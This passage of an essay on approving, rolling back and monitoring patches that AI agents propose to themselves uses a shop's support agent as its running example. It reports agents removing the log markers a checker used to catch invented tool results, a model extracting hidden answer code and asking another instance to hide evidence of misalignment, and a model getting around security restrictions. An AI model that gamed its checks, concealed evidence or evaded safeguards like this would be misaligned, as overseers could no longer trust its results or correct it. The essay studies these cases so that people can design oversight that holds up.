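Faros's figures on failures are also hard to reconcile. It reports that incidents per month rose 57.9%, while incidents per pull request rose 242.7%. For one fixed group of teams, both could be true only if monthly pull requests had fallen by more than half, yet the report shows output rising. The figures may come from different groups of companies or average the teams in different ways. They don't overturn the steadier results from He and colleagues, but they are a reason to measure incidents as well as reversals.

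*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, including many AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor. Among "fleet operators", developers who run many agents, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the study found any sign of AI use in pull requests, so agents can't explain the whole difference.

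In a smaller sample, Amplifying's *Coding Agents* similarly found no human reviewer on 44.3% of 230 merged pull requests written by agents in May and June 2026. The person who started the agent may still have read the code before merging it, but then the requester would be approving the work, which separation of duties is meant to prevent.

### Approval without attention

A named approver offers little protection if she doesn't read the change. *Approval fatigue* means people examine requests less carefully as the number grows, and *automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. In a study by He and colleagues, the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. This pattern could reflect either approval fatigue or automation bias.

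Approval without comment doesn't prove that the reviewer was careless, since a good change may need no comment. The study by Gallifant and colleagues similarly left it unclear why staff agreed more once they saw an AI system's suggestions. To separate careful approval from habit, a study has to include changes that the researchers know are bad.

The shop can run a small version of that test by occasionally giving the approver an old patch with a known fault, while the release system blocks that patch's fingerprint so that it can't enter service. The approver should know that such checks happen, but not when. Ten checks can reveal an approver who has stopped reading, but they are too few to establish that she is reliable. If she catches all ten planted faults over several months, solving (1 − m)¹⁰ = 0.05, as for rare faults in the canary, puts the upper bound on her miss rate m at about 26%,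 so she might still miss one fault in four.

The planted faults should resemble real ones. If every planted patch contains an obvious error, the approver may learn to look for obvious errors and miss a subtler one, such as an unnecessary permission. The shop should also vary which stage produces evidence of the fault, so she can't rely on the canary results alone.

Sending approvers fewer requests will probably help more than asking them to concentrate harder. In the Self-Healing Harness experiment, which cost $304 to run, 1,244 rules passed the automatic gate. At 15 minutes per rule, an approver would have needed 311 hours, or nearly eight working weeks, to review them. Many of the rules may have needed less time, but an approver couldn't read them all carefully in a few spare hours.

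The shop can instead set a weekly limit based on how many patches its approver can read properly. If there are more patches than that, those that offer the least benefit wait. If nobody answers a request, the incumbent stays in service. The shop shouldn't copy the EU provision under which an authority's silence can count as approval, because the agent could then get patches approved by submitting more than anyone can read.

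### Evidence against outside approval

Research on ordinary software gives another reason to question the approval step. DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a long-running research programme on how organisations deliver software, found that approval by an outside body, such as a manager or a change board, slowed delivery without lowering the rate at which changes failed. Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim reported this in their 2018 book *Accelerate*.

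Sending every patch to a distant committee has serious drawbacks. A board that meets once a week and sees only a summary delays changes, and its members may know too little about the code to find a fault. Delay can also encourage teams to combine several changes into one large release, which is harder to review and reverse.

The finding concerned human teams and external boards, so it doesn't rule out other kinds of review. *Accelerate* recommends peer review, in which a colleague who knows the work examines the code. The evidence also came from surveys, so it can't establish that the boards caused the delays. Organisations with riskier systems may have been more likely to have boards.

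A programmer has usually thought about the purpose of a change before submitting it for review, but when an AI system proposes a change to itself, the approver may be the first person to do so. Removing the approver could then remove the only human judgment in the process, a situation that studies of human teams don't address.

The shop can still apply DORA's lesson by choosing an approver who works closely with the support agent and can decide within a day or two. For lookup-16, the approver needs to read only a few lines of code and a short set of results. Lookup-15 would also need a decision from whoever is responsible for customers' personal data, but the shop has no reason to make every formatting fix wait for that person.

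## Rollback and monitoring after promotion

The approver signs lookup-16, and the release system switches every customer to it. Within a day it will handle more lookups than it did in its entire canary, so faults too rare to appear before may show up. The shop needs a way to detect these faults and roll back to the previous version.

### What has to go back

Switching the running agent back to lookup-14 restores its code, prompts and settings, but lookup-14 will now read data that lookup-16 wrote. For example, lookup-16 might save order numbers in the agent's memory in the cleaned-up form it uses for searching, such as "AB10482". Because lookup-14 needs an exact match, it would find nothing when it searched for one of these saved numbers after the rollback, and some returning customers would get worse service than before the patch.

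*Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), identifies changes in how programs store or exchange data as the most common obstacle to rollback. The remedy is to release such a change in two steps. The first version can read both formats but still writes the old one, and the second starts writing the new one. A team can undo the second step safely because the first version reads both formats, but it can't undo both steps once data exists in the new format. AWS therefore usually waits a few days between them. The shop could more simply store order numbers as printed and clean them up only during a search.

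Some of the notes may also be false. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a snapshot of an agent's whole memory at every write. After a rollback, the agent can read only the chosen snapshot. The framework the system was built on already had a rewind function, but it restores a single session and leaves data shared across sessions unchanged.

Restoring the whole memory also discards true information, such as a new address a customer gave last week. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) separates reusable lessons, which survive a rollback, from observations from the abandoned course of events, which could be mistaken for current facts. The shop could label each note with the version that wrote it, set aside the notes from lookup-16, and put back the ones that record what customers said themselves. Summaries need the same labels, because deleting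 a note doesn't delete a summary made from it.

A rollback also has to restore the previous permissions. Lookup-16 adds no permissions, but if the shop had promoted lookup-15 and then restored only the code, the agent would still have been able to search orders by e-mail address.

### Effects outside the system

*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's own information, which a program can always cut back, from the changes it has made in the world. The paper sorts actions into four classes by how far anyone can undo them. The examples here are from the shop:

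| Class | Example | What the shop can do |
|---|---|---|
| No effect on the world | The agent reads an order | Nothing needed |
| Reversible | It changes a delivery note that hasn't reached the courier | Restore the old note |
| Compensable | It refunds the wrong customer | Recover the money or absorb the loss, and pay the right customer |
| Irreversible | It tells someone what their partner bought | Explain and apologise to both |

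In 1987, database engineers worked out the saga pattern, a procedure for the compensable class. It divides a long job into steps, each with a compensating action, and runs those actions in reverse order if a later step fails. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that apply this idea to agents. SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions when it plans the work, while STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions for a separate undo agent to reverse. In *The Rollback Is the Product* (2026), the software blogger paddo says that a team has to write the correcting transaction before it needs it. The shop should test its refund correction before the agent issues a wrong refund.

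Little research covers rollback and monitoring after promotion. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in 27 of 435 works. Those 27 include systems that only restore a stored fact, and even fewer works deal with payments or messages.

The main risk from lookup-16 is that it gives customers wrong information. The shop can't take back a wrong answer, but it can send a correction if its log records which version gave each answer and whether the match depended on ignoring the formatting. Staff can then contact only the affected customers.

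### Keeping the way back open

After promotion, the shop could leave 5% of customers on lookup-14. This keeps the old version working under current conditions and preserves a control group. If lookup-16 raises the rate of wrong answers from 2% to 4%, the canary formula, adjusted for a new group 19 times as large as the old one, gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.02 × 0.98 + (0.04 × 0.96) / 19] / 0.02² ≈ 424

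cases on lookup-14. At 100 a day, that takes between four and five days, compared with 12 for the canary. But the shop would also have to judge about 8,000 answers from lookup-16, which is practical only if a program does most of the work.

The shop should rehearse the rollback before promotion. AWS does this in a test environment by installing the new version on half the servers, then on the rest, and then rolling back in the same steps. Each stage lasts long enough for every function and background job to run at least once. AWS learned to imitate real conditions closely after two test environments missed faults. One had a single server for each service and the other updated all its servers at once, so the old and new versions never ran side by side. The shop could run lookup-16 on a few hundred simulated conversations, switch back to lookup-14, and replay the protected cases with the memory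 that lookup-16 left behind. Any note containing "AB10482" would then cause trouble in the test instead of in service.

The shop should choose its rollback triggers in advance, as with the canary's stop conditions. Amazon ECS, a service for running packaged software, can roll back automatically when programs fail to start or when an alarm detects a problem such as slow responses. AWS's *Amazon ECS introduces 1-click rollbacks for service deployments* (2025) announced a manual option for failures that neither check detects. Both checks would miss an agent that replies promptly and politely but describes the wrong parcel. The shop's triggers should therefore include complaints, repeated questions about the same order and errors that staff find in a daily sample. The employee on duty should be able to start a rollback without waiting for the approver.

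### Why withdrawal can be more automatic than promotion

AWS's *Build safe and resilient deployment pipelines for Amazon ECS* describes a release process in which a new version waits until a person records an approval, but a failed check rolls it back automatically.

A rough calculation shows why this makes sense. On the 400 new cases, lookup-16 solved 17 more than lookup-14. If those cases are typical, withdrawing a sound patch would cost about 85 failed lookups a day. Suppose an alarm points to a fault that would do as much net harm each day as 400 failed lookups. If p is the probability that the fault is real, the shop should withdraw the patch when

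p × 400 > (1 − p) × 85,

which means when p is above about 18%. By the same reasoning, it should promote a patch under similar suspicion only if it is at least 82% sure that the patch is sound. An alarm will often provide enough evidence for withdrawal but rarely enough for promotion. A mistaken withdrawal is also easier to correct, since the shop can promote the same files again once it has checked the alarm.

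According to paddo, the payments company Stripe released its payment software 5,978 times in one year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of those releases, while reliability stayed above 99.999%. This suggests that a company can have frequent automatic rollbacks and remain reliable. It doesn't show that the rollbacks were usually right, because Stripe didn't report how many were false alarms.

The argument depends on the old version being safe to return to. If a patch closed a security hole, rolling it back reopens the hole, and an attacker who learned how to trigger a rollback could remove the protection at will. The automation can also be faulty. In October 2025, two copies of an AWS program were updating the address records for a database service. One applied an outdated plan, and the other's cleanup then deleted the record in use. The database was down for nearly three hours, according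 to paddo.

The shop's automation should therefore only be allowed to switch to one named version that passed the rehearsal. It shouldn't delete anything, and if the alarm continues after the switch, it should call a person instead of trying an even older version. People also have to decide what to do next, and AWS advises teams to consider rolling back other environments that could have the same fault, even if no customer there has noticed it yet.

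### Knight Capital, August 2012

Returning to old code can make a failure worse. This happened at the American broker Knight Capital, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the order's findings.

Knight's router divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In 2003, the company stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Two years later, it moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order had been filled, and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had activated the old function. It installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight didn't require a second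 person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

On 1 August, the seven updated servers processed orders correctly. On the eighth server, flagged orders activated Power Peg, whose check for when to stop no longer worked. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than four million trades, and Knight ultimately lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails that included the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these e-mails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Knight also had no control that would automatically stop the router if it malfunctioned.

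While the router was still trading, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers began to run Power Peg as well.

Reversing the most recent change is often right, but Knight restored its old code without restoring the conditions in which that code had worked. The flag now had a new meaning, and Knight had moved the counter seven years earlier. The SEC criticised Knight's lack of clear guidance on when to disconnect a failing system from the market. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges in the SEC's first enforcement action under its market access rule (SEC, 2013).

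The shop needs a safe stop as well as a rollback. If neither the new version nor the previous one can be trusted, the agent should tell the customer it can't look up orders at the moment and pass them to a person.

### OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI used a stop of this kind with a new model built to work alone for very long periods. The model wasn't a patch that a model had proposed to itself, but the steps for withdrawing and restoring it would suit either. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026), the company had given some staff monitored access to the model, then paused access after the model got around security restrictions in ways that earlier tests hadn't anticipated.

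The company turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions during long sessions. It also added a monitor that examines each session as a whole, because individually acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. By 20 July, it had observed no serious circumvention in several weeks of renewed use.

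OpenAI published no catch rates, and it judged the severity of the misses itself. The model also didn't necessarily repeat its earlier actions during replay. The result supports a limited return under supervision, which is what OpenAI chose, but it would be weak evidence for a general release.

### Testing changes together and retiring old ones

Changes that pass separately can cause harm together. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on sycophancy*, was that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have caused the problem. OpenAI rolled the update back in stages, first for free users and later for paying users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after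 complaints about tone* (2025).

The decline of an agent whose rules had each passed the replay gate individually supports the same conclusion. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* adds that replaying stored cases may miss such a decline because the replay may not reproduce what the agent retrieves from a crowded memory in live use. Testing every pair of changes isn't practical either, since 20 changes make 190 pairs. Instead, the shop can repeat its comparison of the current version with the last fully reviewed one every month, and look for the cause only if the current version does worse.

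Removing old changes keeps the collection manageable. The system in *RRSI* (2026) shows the agent which parts of its harness have not benefited from recent edits, so that the agent can propose removing what those edits added. The shop could give every change a review date and then compare the current version with and without that change. Finding no difference on a few hundred cases doesn't prove that a rule is useless, because the rule may deal with something rare. The reviewer should also test both versions on the failures that originally justified the rule. Those cases should stay in the protected set after the rule is removed.

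Removal is also a change, so it should go through the gate. Once it passes, the shop should delete the old code from the live system, since Knight's dormant function caused damage nine years after the company stopped using it. The shop can keep Lookup-14 in storage as a complete version with its own settings and tests.

### Tracing a late failure

Several overlapping changes can make the cause of a decline hard to find. In spring 2026, users of Anthropic's programming agent complained for weeks about its quality. LeadDev lists three causes. On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default reasoning effort. On 26 March, a bug began discarding the model's earlier reasoning during a session. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words, then reversed it four days later.

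The symptoms varied widely because each change affected different users at different times, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* states that the company had fixed all three problems by 20 April.

Suppose something similar happens to the shop. Six weeks after promoting lookup-16, it has also promoted lookup-17, which shortens replies, lookup-18, which retries failed searches, and lookup-19, which remembers recent orders. Then two customers receive the status of a stranger's parcel. Nobody in the group still using lookup-14 has reported this, which suggests that one of the four newer changes may be responsible, although a group that small could have avoided the problem by chance.

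A binary search can narrow down the possible causes. When the shop replays the two conversations, the error appears on lookup-17 and lookup-16 but not on lookup-14, so the formatting fix is involved. Sixteen changes would need only four such tests, each repeated several times to allow for the model's randomness. If two changes cause a fault only in combination, the search will find the later one, even if it would be better to repair the earlier one.

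Good records shorten the search. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) files every accepted edit under the problem it was meant to solve, along with its rationale and its predicted and measured effects. Such records work best when each change is tested separately, because edits bundled into one candidate share a single result.

In this case, part of the cause is outside the agent. The shop has started to split large orders, and it labels the second parcel of order AB-1048 as "AB-1048-2". Because lookup-16 removes hyphens, it reads both this label and another customer's order, AB-10482, as "AB10482". The patch was sound when the approver signed it. A search through the agent's versions finds the formatting fix but not the new labels, so the shop also needs a dated list of changes to its other systems.

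Returning everyone to lookup-14 stops the disclosures but also removes three useful changes. Removing only the formatting fix would keep those three, but nobody has tested them without it. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) describes a system that faced this choice when a set of edits fell short. It removed one rule and retested the rest. It did this three times, and the remaining edits passed only once.

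The shop should go back to lookup-14 as soon as it has checked that this version handles the new parcel labels. It should also use the log to find everyone who may have received a stranger's details. The agent can then propose lookup-20, which keeps the later changes but asks the customer to check the number whenever it could match two orders. The two failed conversations become protected cases, and lookup-20 goes through the gate from the beginning.

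## Why automatic promotion is often switched off

By the time lookup-20 reaches the approver, programs have compared it with the incumbent at every stage. The shop could let another program promote any patch that passes, which would deploy fixes sooner. Some research systems accept their own changes this way, but product developers often leave the last step to a person.

Teams switch off automatic promotion for several reasons. A change can score well on the measure used to judge it without improving the system, and an automated judge may miss the same faults as the proposer. One change can also affect how the system judges the next. Some harm is irreversible, and someone has to be accountable for the result. These reasons aren't equally strong, and some are better arguments for improving the tests than for requiring human approval.

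### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a programming agent that rewrites its own code, with no person deciding which versions to keep. The experiment began with one simple agent, made of a fixed language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Each round had four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score raises an agent's chance of selection and having many offspring lowers it, but every agent keeps some chance.
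2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs and proposes one feature to add.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks. If the agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

Every new agent attempted 10 tasks. Those that passed attempted 50 more, and the top scorers another 140. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, a separate run raised the success rate from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and a routine that tried a problem several times and chose the best attempt.

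In 2025, a score of 50% on SWE-bench Verified was comparable to that of the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's team had reproduced. Confidence in the benchmark has since fallen. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The company had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The research organisation Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

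Most of the improvement was still probably real. The first and last agents used the same language model, so its exposure to the benchmark in training can't easily explain the difference between them. Picking the best of many noisy scores tends to overstate the winner's ability, but with 200 tasks the standard error is only about 3.5 points. The agent developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score, although it was never tested on Polyglot during development.

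The archive accepts agents on much weaker evidence than a promotion gate should require. Twice in the best agent's ancestry, a version scored lower than its parent but led to a better one later. A gate that required every version to outscore its parent would have rejected both. Zhang and colleagues could accept weaker evidence because nobody relied on the agents. They ran them in sandboxes with time limits and limited network access, confined the changes to the agents' own code, kept a traceable record of every version and never deployed the results in real development work.

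The outer process, which maintained the archive and chose the parents, stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a limited computing budget and suggest that later versions could let the agent edit that process too. In their safety discussion, they also raise the option of an unmodifiable part that could evaluate and halt the rest of the system.

### Changes that exploit the measure

*SpecBench* (2026) points out that a single code edit can introduce a shortcut that passes the tests while violating the specification. An appendix to the Darwin Gödel Machine paper describes a clear case. The language model sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result without using the tool when its input was very long. It might report that every test had passed when it had run none. The researchers asked the system to fix this and scored each new agent with a checker that relied on markers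 in the agent's logs.

One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two changes. It had disobeyed its instructions and removed the markers that the checker used to detect invented results, which the model could still produce. Another agent had made real progress on the problem but scored 1.67. An automatic gate that promoted the highest scorer would have chosen the agent that disabled the check.

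The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents and found that this kind of gaming was more frequent when the code was visible. Hiding it didn't stop the gaming, because the agents could still edit the logs that the checker read. Moving the logging into protected code would have prevented this without an approver. But somebody has to realise that the checker depends on the logging, and a person who reads the edit has a good chance of noticing that the markers are gone.

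Gaming can also make a measurement almost meaningless. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half the time. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness, and the estimate depended on how it scored those attempts:

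| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. A gate that counted passed tasks would have used the last one, which is about 24 times the first. A gate that relied on such tasks would have the same difficulty with a patch, although GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't modifying itself in this evaluation.

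Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, looked for this problem in the published records of five research systems. They define tampering, regardless of intent, as changes that compromise how a system runs, scores, selects or records its versions, or what it passes on to later ones. In their illustration, two lines in an otherwise harmless edit replace the measured accuracy with a perfect 1.0.

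An AI auditor, GPT-5.6 Luna, flagged tampering in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's rounds and 73.6% of the rounds of its successor, HyperAgents. For the other three systems, the share ranged from 18.3% to 84.6%. Nobody has verified these judgments individually. In a test with planted edits, Luna caught 74.9% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. At that rate, a round with ten harmless edits would have a 48% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. The harmless edits in the test were designed to resemble tampering, so ordinary ones may cause fewer false alarms. The audit gives good reason to inspect these systems, but its percentages are poor estimates of how often they tamper.

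Automatic selection doesn't always encourage cheating, either. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a line of agents selected only by a numerical grade. The researchers tested three of them on a different kind of work, writing fast low-level code. The first agent gamed the measure in 55% of 38 cases, a later one in 39% and the last in 32%. An agent designed by people did so in 39%. The last agent gamed the measure in about three fewer cases than the human-designed one, which could be chance, but the trend across the three agents is the opposite of what we would expect if automatic selection encouraged cheating.

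### What theory says about a perfect gate

Better tests can't remove the problem completely. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no program acting as a gate can accept every possible change that is an improvement and reject every one that isn't.

Suppose such a gate existed. Let the incumbent output 0 on some task where 1 is the right answer. It is then possible to write a candidate that runs the gate on its own code and does the reverse of what the verdict implies:

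- If the gate accepts the candidate, it outputs 0.
- If the gate rejects the candidate, it outputs 1.

If the gate accepts the change, it lets through one that improves nothing, but if it rejects the change, it blocks a real improvement. The construction needs a program that can refer to its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computer science, guarantees that one exists. A gate that makes random choices has the same problem, even if it is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time.

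The proof is weaker support for human approval than it first appears. A gate that rejects everything never makes a false acceptance, so the proof doesn't rule out a very cautious automatic gate that misses some improvements. It also doesn't show that people would do better, since they can't predict the behaviour of every program either. The shop's patch, moreover, is a few lines of lookup code that doesn't contain a copy of the gate.

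In another result from Moser and colleagues, closer to the shop's situation, the guarantees hold again if the gate tests a limited number of candidates for a limited time, but only for the score measured in that time. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of changes in which every step raises the measured score and lowers the true one.

For example, suppose the shop counts a case as solved if the customer doesn't write again within a day. A patch that made the agent slightly more discouraging would raise that score, and another such patch would raise it again. An approver might ask why fewer customers were writing back, but the shop could also detect the problem automatically with a second measure, such as the number of customers who phone instead.

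### Judges with the proposer's blind spots

If one model writes a patch and judges it, the same mistake can pass both steps. The experiment by Wang and colleagues partly tests this, because GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the planted edits and was also one of the auditors. Sol showed no sign of trouble recognising its own tampering. It found 86.7% of the planted edits, more than any other auditor, while Claude Opus 5, from a different company, found 84.2%.

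However, Sol wrote those edits on request, so the experiment doesn't cover unintentional mistakes, in which the model treats a faulty change as correct.

Copies of a model can also influence one another. According to METR, the incidents OpenAI reported with GPT-5.6 Sol included attempts to tell another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. The shop should prevent the proposing agent from sending messages to the judge. A comment in the patch could still contain instructions, so the judge's approval shouldn't be enough on its own.

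This argument supports using judges that fail in different ways. A person can help because she may know things the records don't contain, such as that couples often share an e-mail address. But if she reads only a summary written by the model that proposed the change, she may miss the same faults. An exact comparison with the correct order number doesn't have this problem, so the argument is weak where exact checks are possible.

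### Changes that affect the next decision

A change to the evidence the gate uses can distort every later decision, whereas a wrong answer affects only one customer. Suppose the agent starts summarising its conversations, and the gate picks future test cases from those summaries. If the agent describes abandoned conversations as resolved, those failures never become test cases. Every later patch will then look better than it is, even though the gate itself hasn't changed.

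Tampering can survive for many rounds. Wang and colleagues report that the changes their auditor flagged often persisted in the ancestry of a system's best agent. These findings are unverified, but the mechanism is plausible because later versions inherit code from earlier ones.

Most research systems keep the evaluator fixed, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that even the HyperAgents experiments did so. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) instead lets the system search for better evaluators. A new evaluator must first pass a check against known correct answers that don't depend on any evaluator.

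A change in permissions can also make old evidence insufficient. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) asks whether an earlier evaluation still suffices after the conditions for authorising a use have changed. If the shop let its lookup tool cancel orders as well as read them, the earlier tests would provide little evidence about the new risk, even if the code for finding orders stayed the same.

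I think the strongest argument against fully automatic promotion is that once a change has affected the gate's evidence, the gate's own results can't establish that the evidence is still sound. Someone or something outside the loop has to check it. But this is no reason to wait for a person when a patch clearly doesn't affect the evidence.

### Irreversible harm and responsibility

Neither an approver nor a program can undo the disclosure of someone's address. The approver helps only if she foresees it, as she did when she refused lookup-15. She had to judge which risks the shop may take, and no number of test cases could have settled that.

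Still, the approver might miss the next patch with the same flaw. A rule that stops the agent from searching by e-mail address protects customers from all such patches, including those that reach her when she is busy. The possibility of irreversible harm is therefore a reason to restrict what the agent can do, and to require a person's approval before anyone loosens the restriction.

The remaining argument is about responsibility: a customer harmed by a patch should be able to get an explanation and a remedy from somebody who can change the system. *SFA-Bench White Paper v1.0* (Neal, 2026), published on a European Commission community site, proposes that a system suggesting an improvement must not control the judge, the test conditions, the final approval or the record of versions. It gives the final approval to a person.

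But a named person can take responsibility without signing every patch. The head of customer service already answers for refunds that staff make under a rule she set, though she never sees most of them. Her signature on a patch she hasn't read would give the customer somebody to blame without showing that anyone had considered the risk.

### What projects do by default

Several projects document that they do not promote changes automatically by default. Knuckles Team's *Enabling Autonomous Evolution* is the guide to agent-utilities, a platform for AI agents whose main self-improvement loops are off until the operator enables them. Once enabled, the loops only write proposals. A further setting lets a proposal become active automatically if it scores at least 0.85 for quality and passes a regression test and two sets of rules. The guide advises keeping this setting off "until you trust the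 proposal stream".

Even with the setting on, a code change reaches only a separate copy of the code on the operator's machine, and a person must merge it. The platform also tests each capability in that copy and discards the copy if any score falls below its earlier level.

Director-AI, a library of automated guards for AI systems, separates approving a change from deploying it. According to Anulum's *Self-Improving Guard Loop*, the library can propose a new threshold for a guard once it has at least 32 pieces of reviewed feedback and a sufficiently narrow confidence interval. The proposal must specify a version to restore. One function records an approval and another releases the approved proposal, but neither changes the running system. That requires a separate deployment step, which a person reviews.

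Nous Research's Hermes Agent is a counterexample. According to the company's *Skills System*, the agent writes and edits its own skills without approval by default, including during a background review after a conversation. Users can switch on approval, which holds every edit until they have seen it. *Skills System* suggests this for secure environments and for small models that misjudge what they have learned. The company's separate Hermes Agent Self-Evolution project submits changes only as pull requests.

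| System | Default | When a change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent Self-Evolution | Submits a pull request | When a person merges it |
| agent-utilities | Main loops off, and proposals only once they are on | When a person promotes it, unless the operator allows automatic promotion (code still needs a human merge) |
| Director-AI | Releases an approved proposal | When a separate deployment step applies it |
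| Hermes Agent's skills | Writes and edits skills freely | At once, unless the user turns on approval |
| Darwin Gödel Machine and HyperAgents | Accept new versions automatically | At once, but only within the experiment |

These examples show a design pattern, but they can't show that automatic promotion is off in most products. A search found no survey of how often developers choose this pattern.

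Hermes relies on being able to undo changes, while the other products rely on prior approval. Nous Research's *Curator* describes a ledger that records every change to a skill and lets the user undo a single edit. A broader process that merges overlapping skills is off by default, partly because it makes large structural changes. The system saves a snapshot before running it.

But the ledger doesn't block edits. If the system fails to record an edit, the edit still takes effect, and the user may have no earlier version to restore. A team that relies on rollback instead of approval should refuse any change it can't record.

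### The case for automatic promotion

A fair comparison would be between an automatic gate and the approval that organisations actually get. Reviewers are already a bottleneck, so careful approval of every patch may cost more than an organisation would pay.

Waiting also leaves known faults in service. Lookup-16 prevents about 85 failed lookups a day, so a two-day wait for approval costs customers about 170. Suppose 5% of the patches that pass every automated stage are harmful and the approver catches 70% of those. Her review then prevents one harmful promotion for every 29 or so patches. For the review to prevent as much harm as the delay causes, each harmful patch would have to cost

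(0.95 × 170) / (0.05 × 0.70) ≈ 4,600

failed lookups before the shop withdrew it. A fault that causes 400 a day would have to go unnoticed for more than 11 days. With good monitoring and a rehearsed rollback, the shop should usually do better than that, so on these invented figures the approval step harms customers overall. For a security fix, the delay could be worse, because attackers can use the flaw while the patch waits.

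Programs are also more consistent than tired people, applying the same checks to the last patch of the week as to the first, and the shop can measure how well they work. The approver caught all ten planted faults, which left the upper bound on the approver's miss rate at about 26%. A program can be tested on 1,000 planted faults overnight. If it catches them all, the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 0.3%, at least for faults like those planted.

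Experience with unattended gates is also fairly encouraging. In the Self-Healing Harness experiment, agents whose rules no person had approved scored slightly higher on average than their unmodified counterparts. Statistical gates can limit how often useless changes get through. In ordinary software, teams that practise continuous deployment have for years released builds without a person approving each one.

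This case is strong, but it depends on the shop being able to detect the harms and add them up. The calculation above can't sensibly compare a failed lookup with a disclosed address. Consistency can also be a weakness, because a program that misses one kind of fault will miss it every time, and an agent that keeps submitting patches may drift towards ones with that fault. People's mistakes vary more, which makes them harder to exploit.

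### What still applies to small, reversible changes

A short change can have a large effect. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, the agent that disabled the check did so by editing a few lines of logging. Restoring the old file would have been easy, but if a gate had promoted that agent based on its score, every later version could have been built on it. For automatic promotion, the size of a change should be judged by how much it can affect, including the evidence used for later decisions.

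Lookup-16 meets that standard reasonably well. It changes how one tool compares order numbers and needs no new permission. The shop can check its answers against the correct orders, so shared blind spots matter less. A wrong answer can still do some harm that a rollback won't undo, as the clash with the new parcel labels showed, but human approval didn't prevent that harm either.

For changes like this, the case for requiring human approval of every patch is weak. The team still needs to keep the evidence out of the agent's reach, check a sample of promoted changes for gaming, and name a person who is responsible for the rule that promoted them. A person would still need to decide on the e-mail fallback individually, even if it took only a few lines of code.

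## Approving a class of changes in advance

To avoid reading every patch, the head of customer service can approve a kind of change, along with its limits and tests, before the agent writes any patch of that kind. A program then promotes the patches that stay within the limits and pass the tests, and everything else still goes to her for approval.

IT departments have long approved routine work in advance. In ITIL, a widely used set of practices for running IT services, a low-risk job with standing permission is a "standard change". Medical regulators have written much more detailed rules because manufacturers want to keep retraining the software in a device after approval.

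### Plans for medical devices in the United States

A manufacturer ordinarily needs a new submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, the manufacturer can instead submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. If FDA authorises the plan, changes consistent with it need no further submission.

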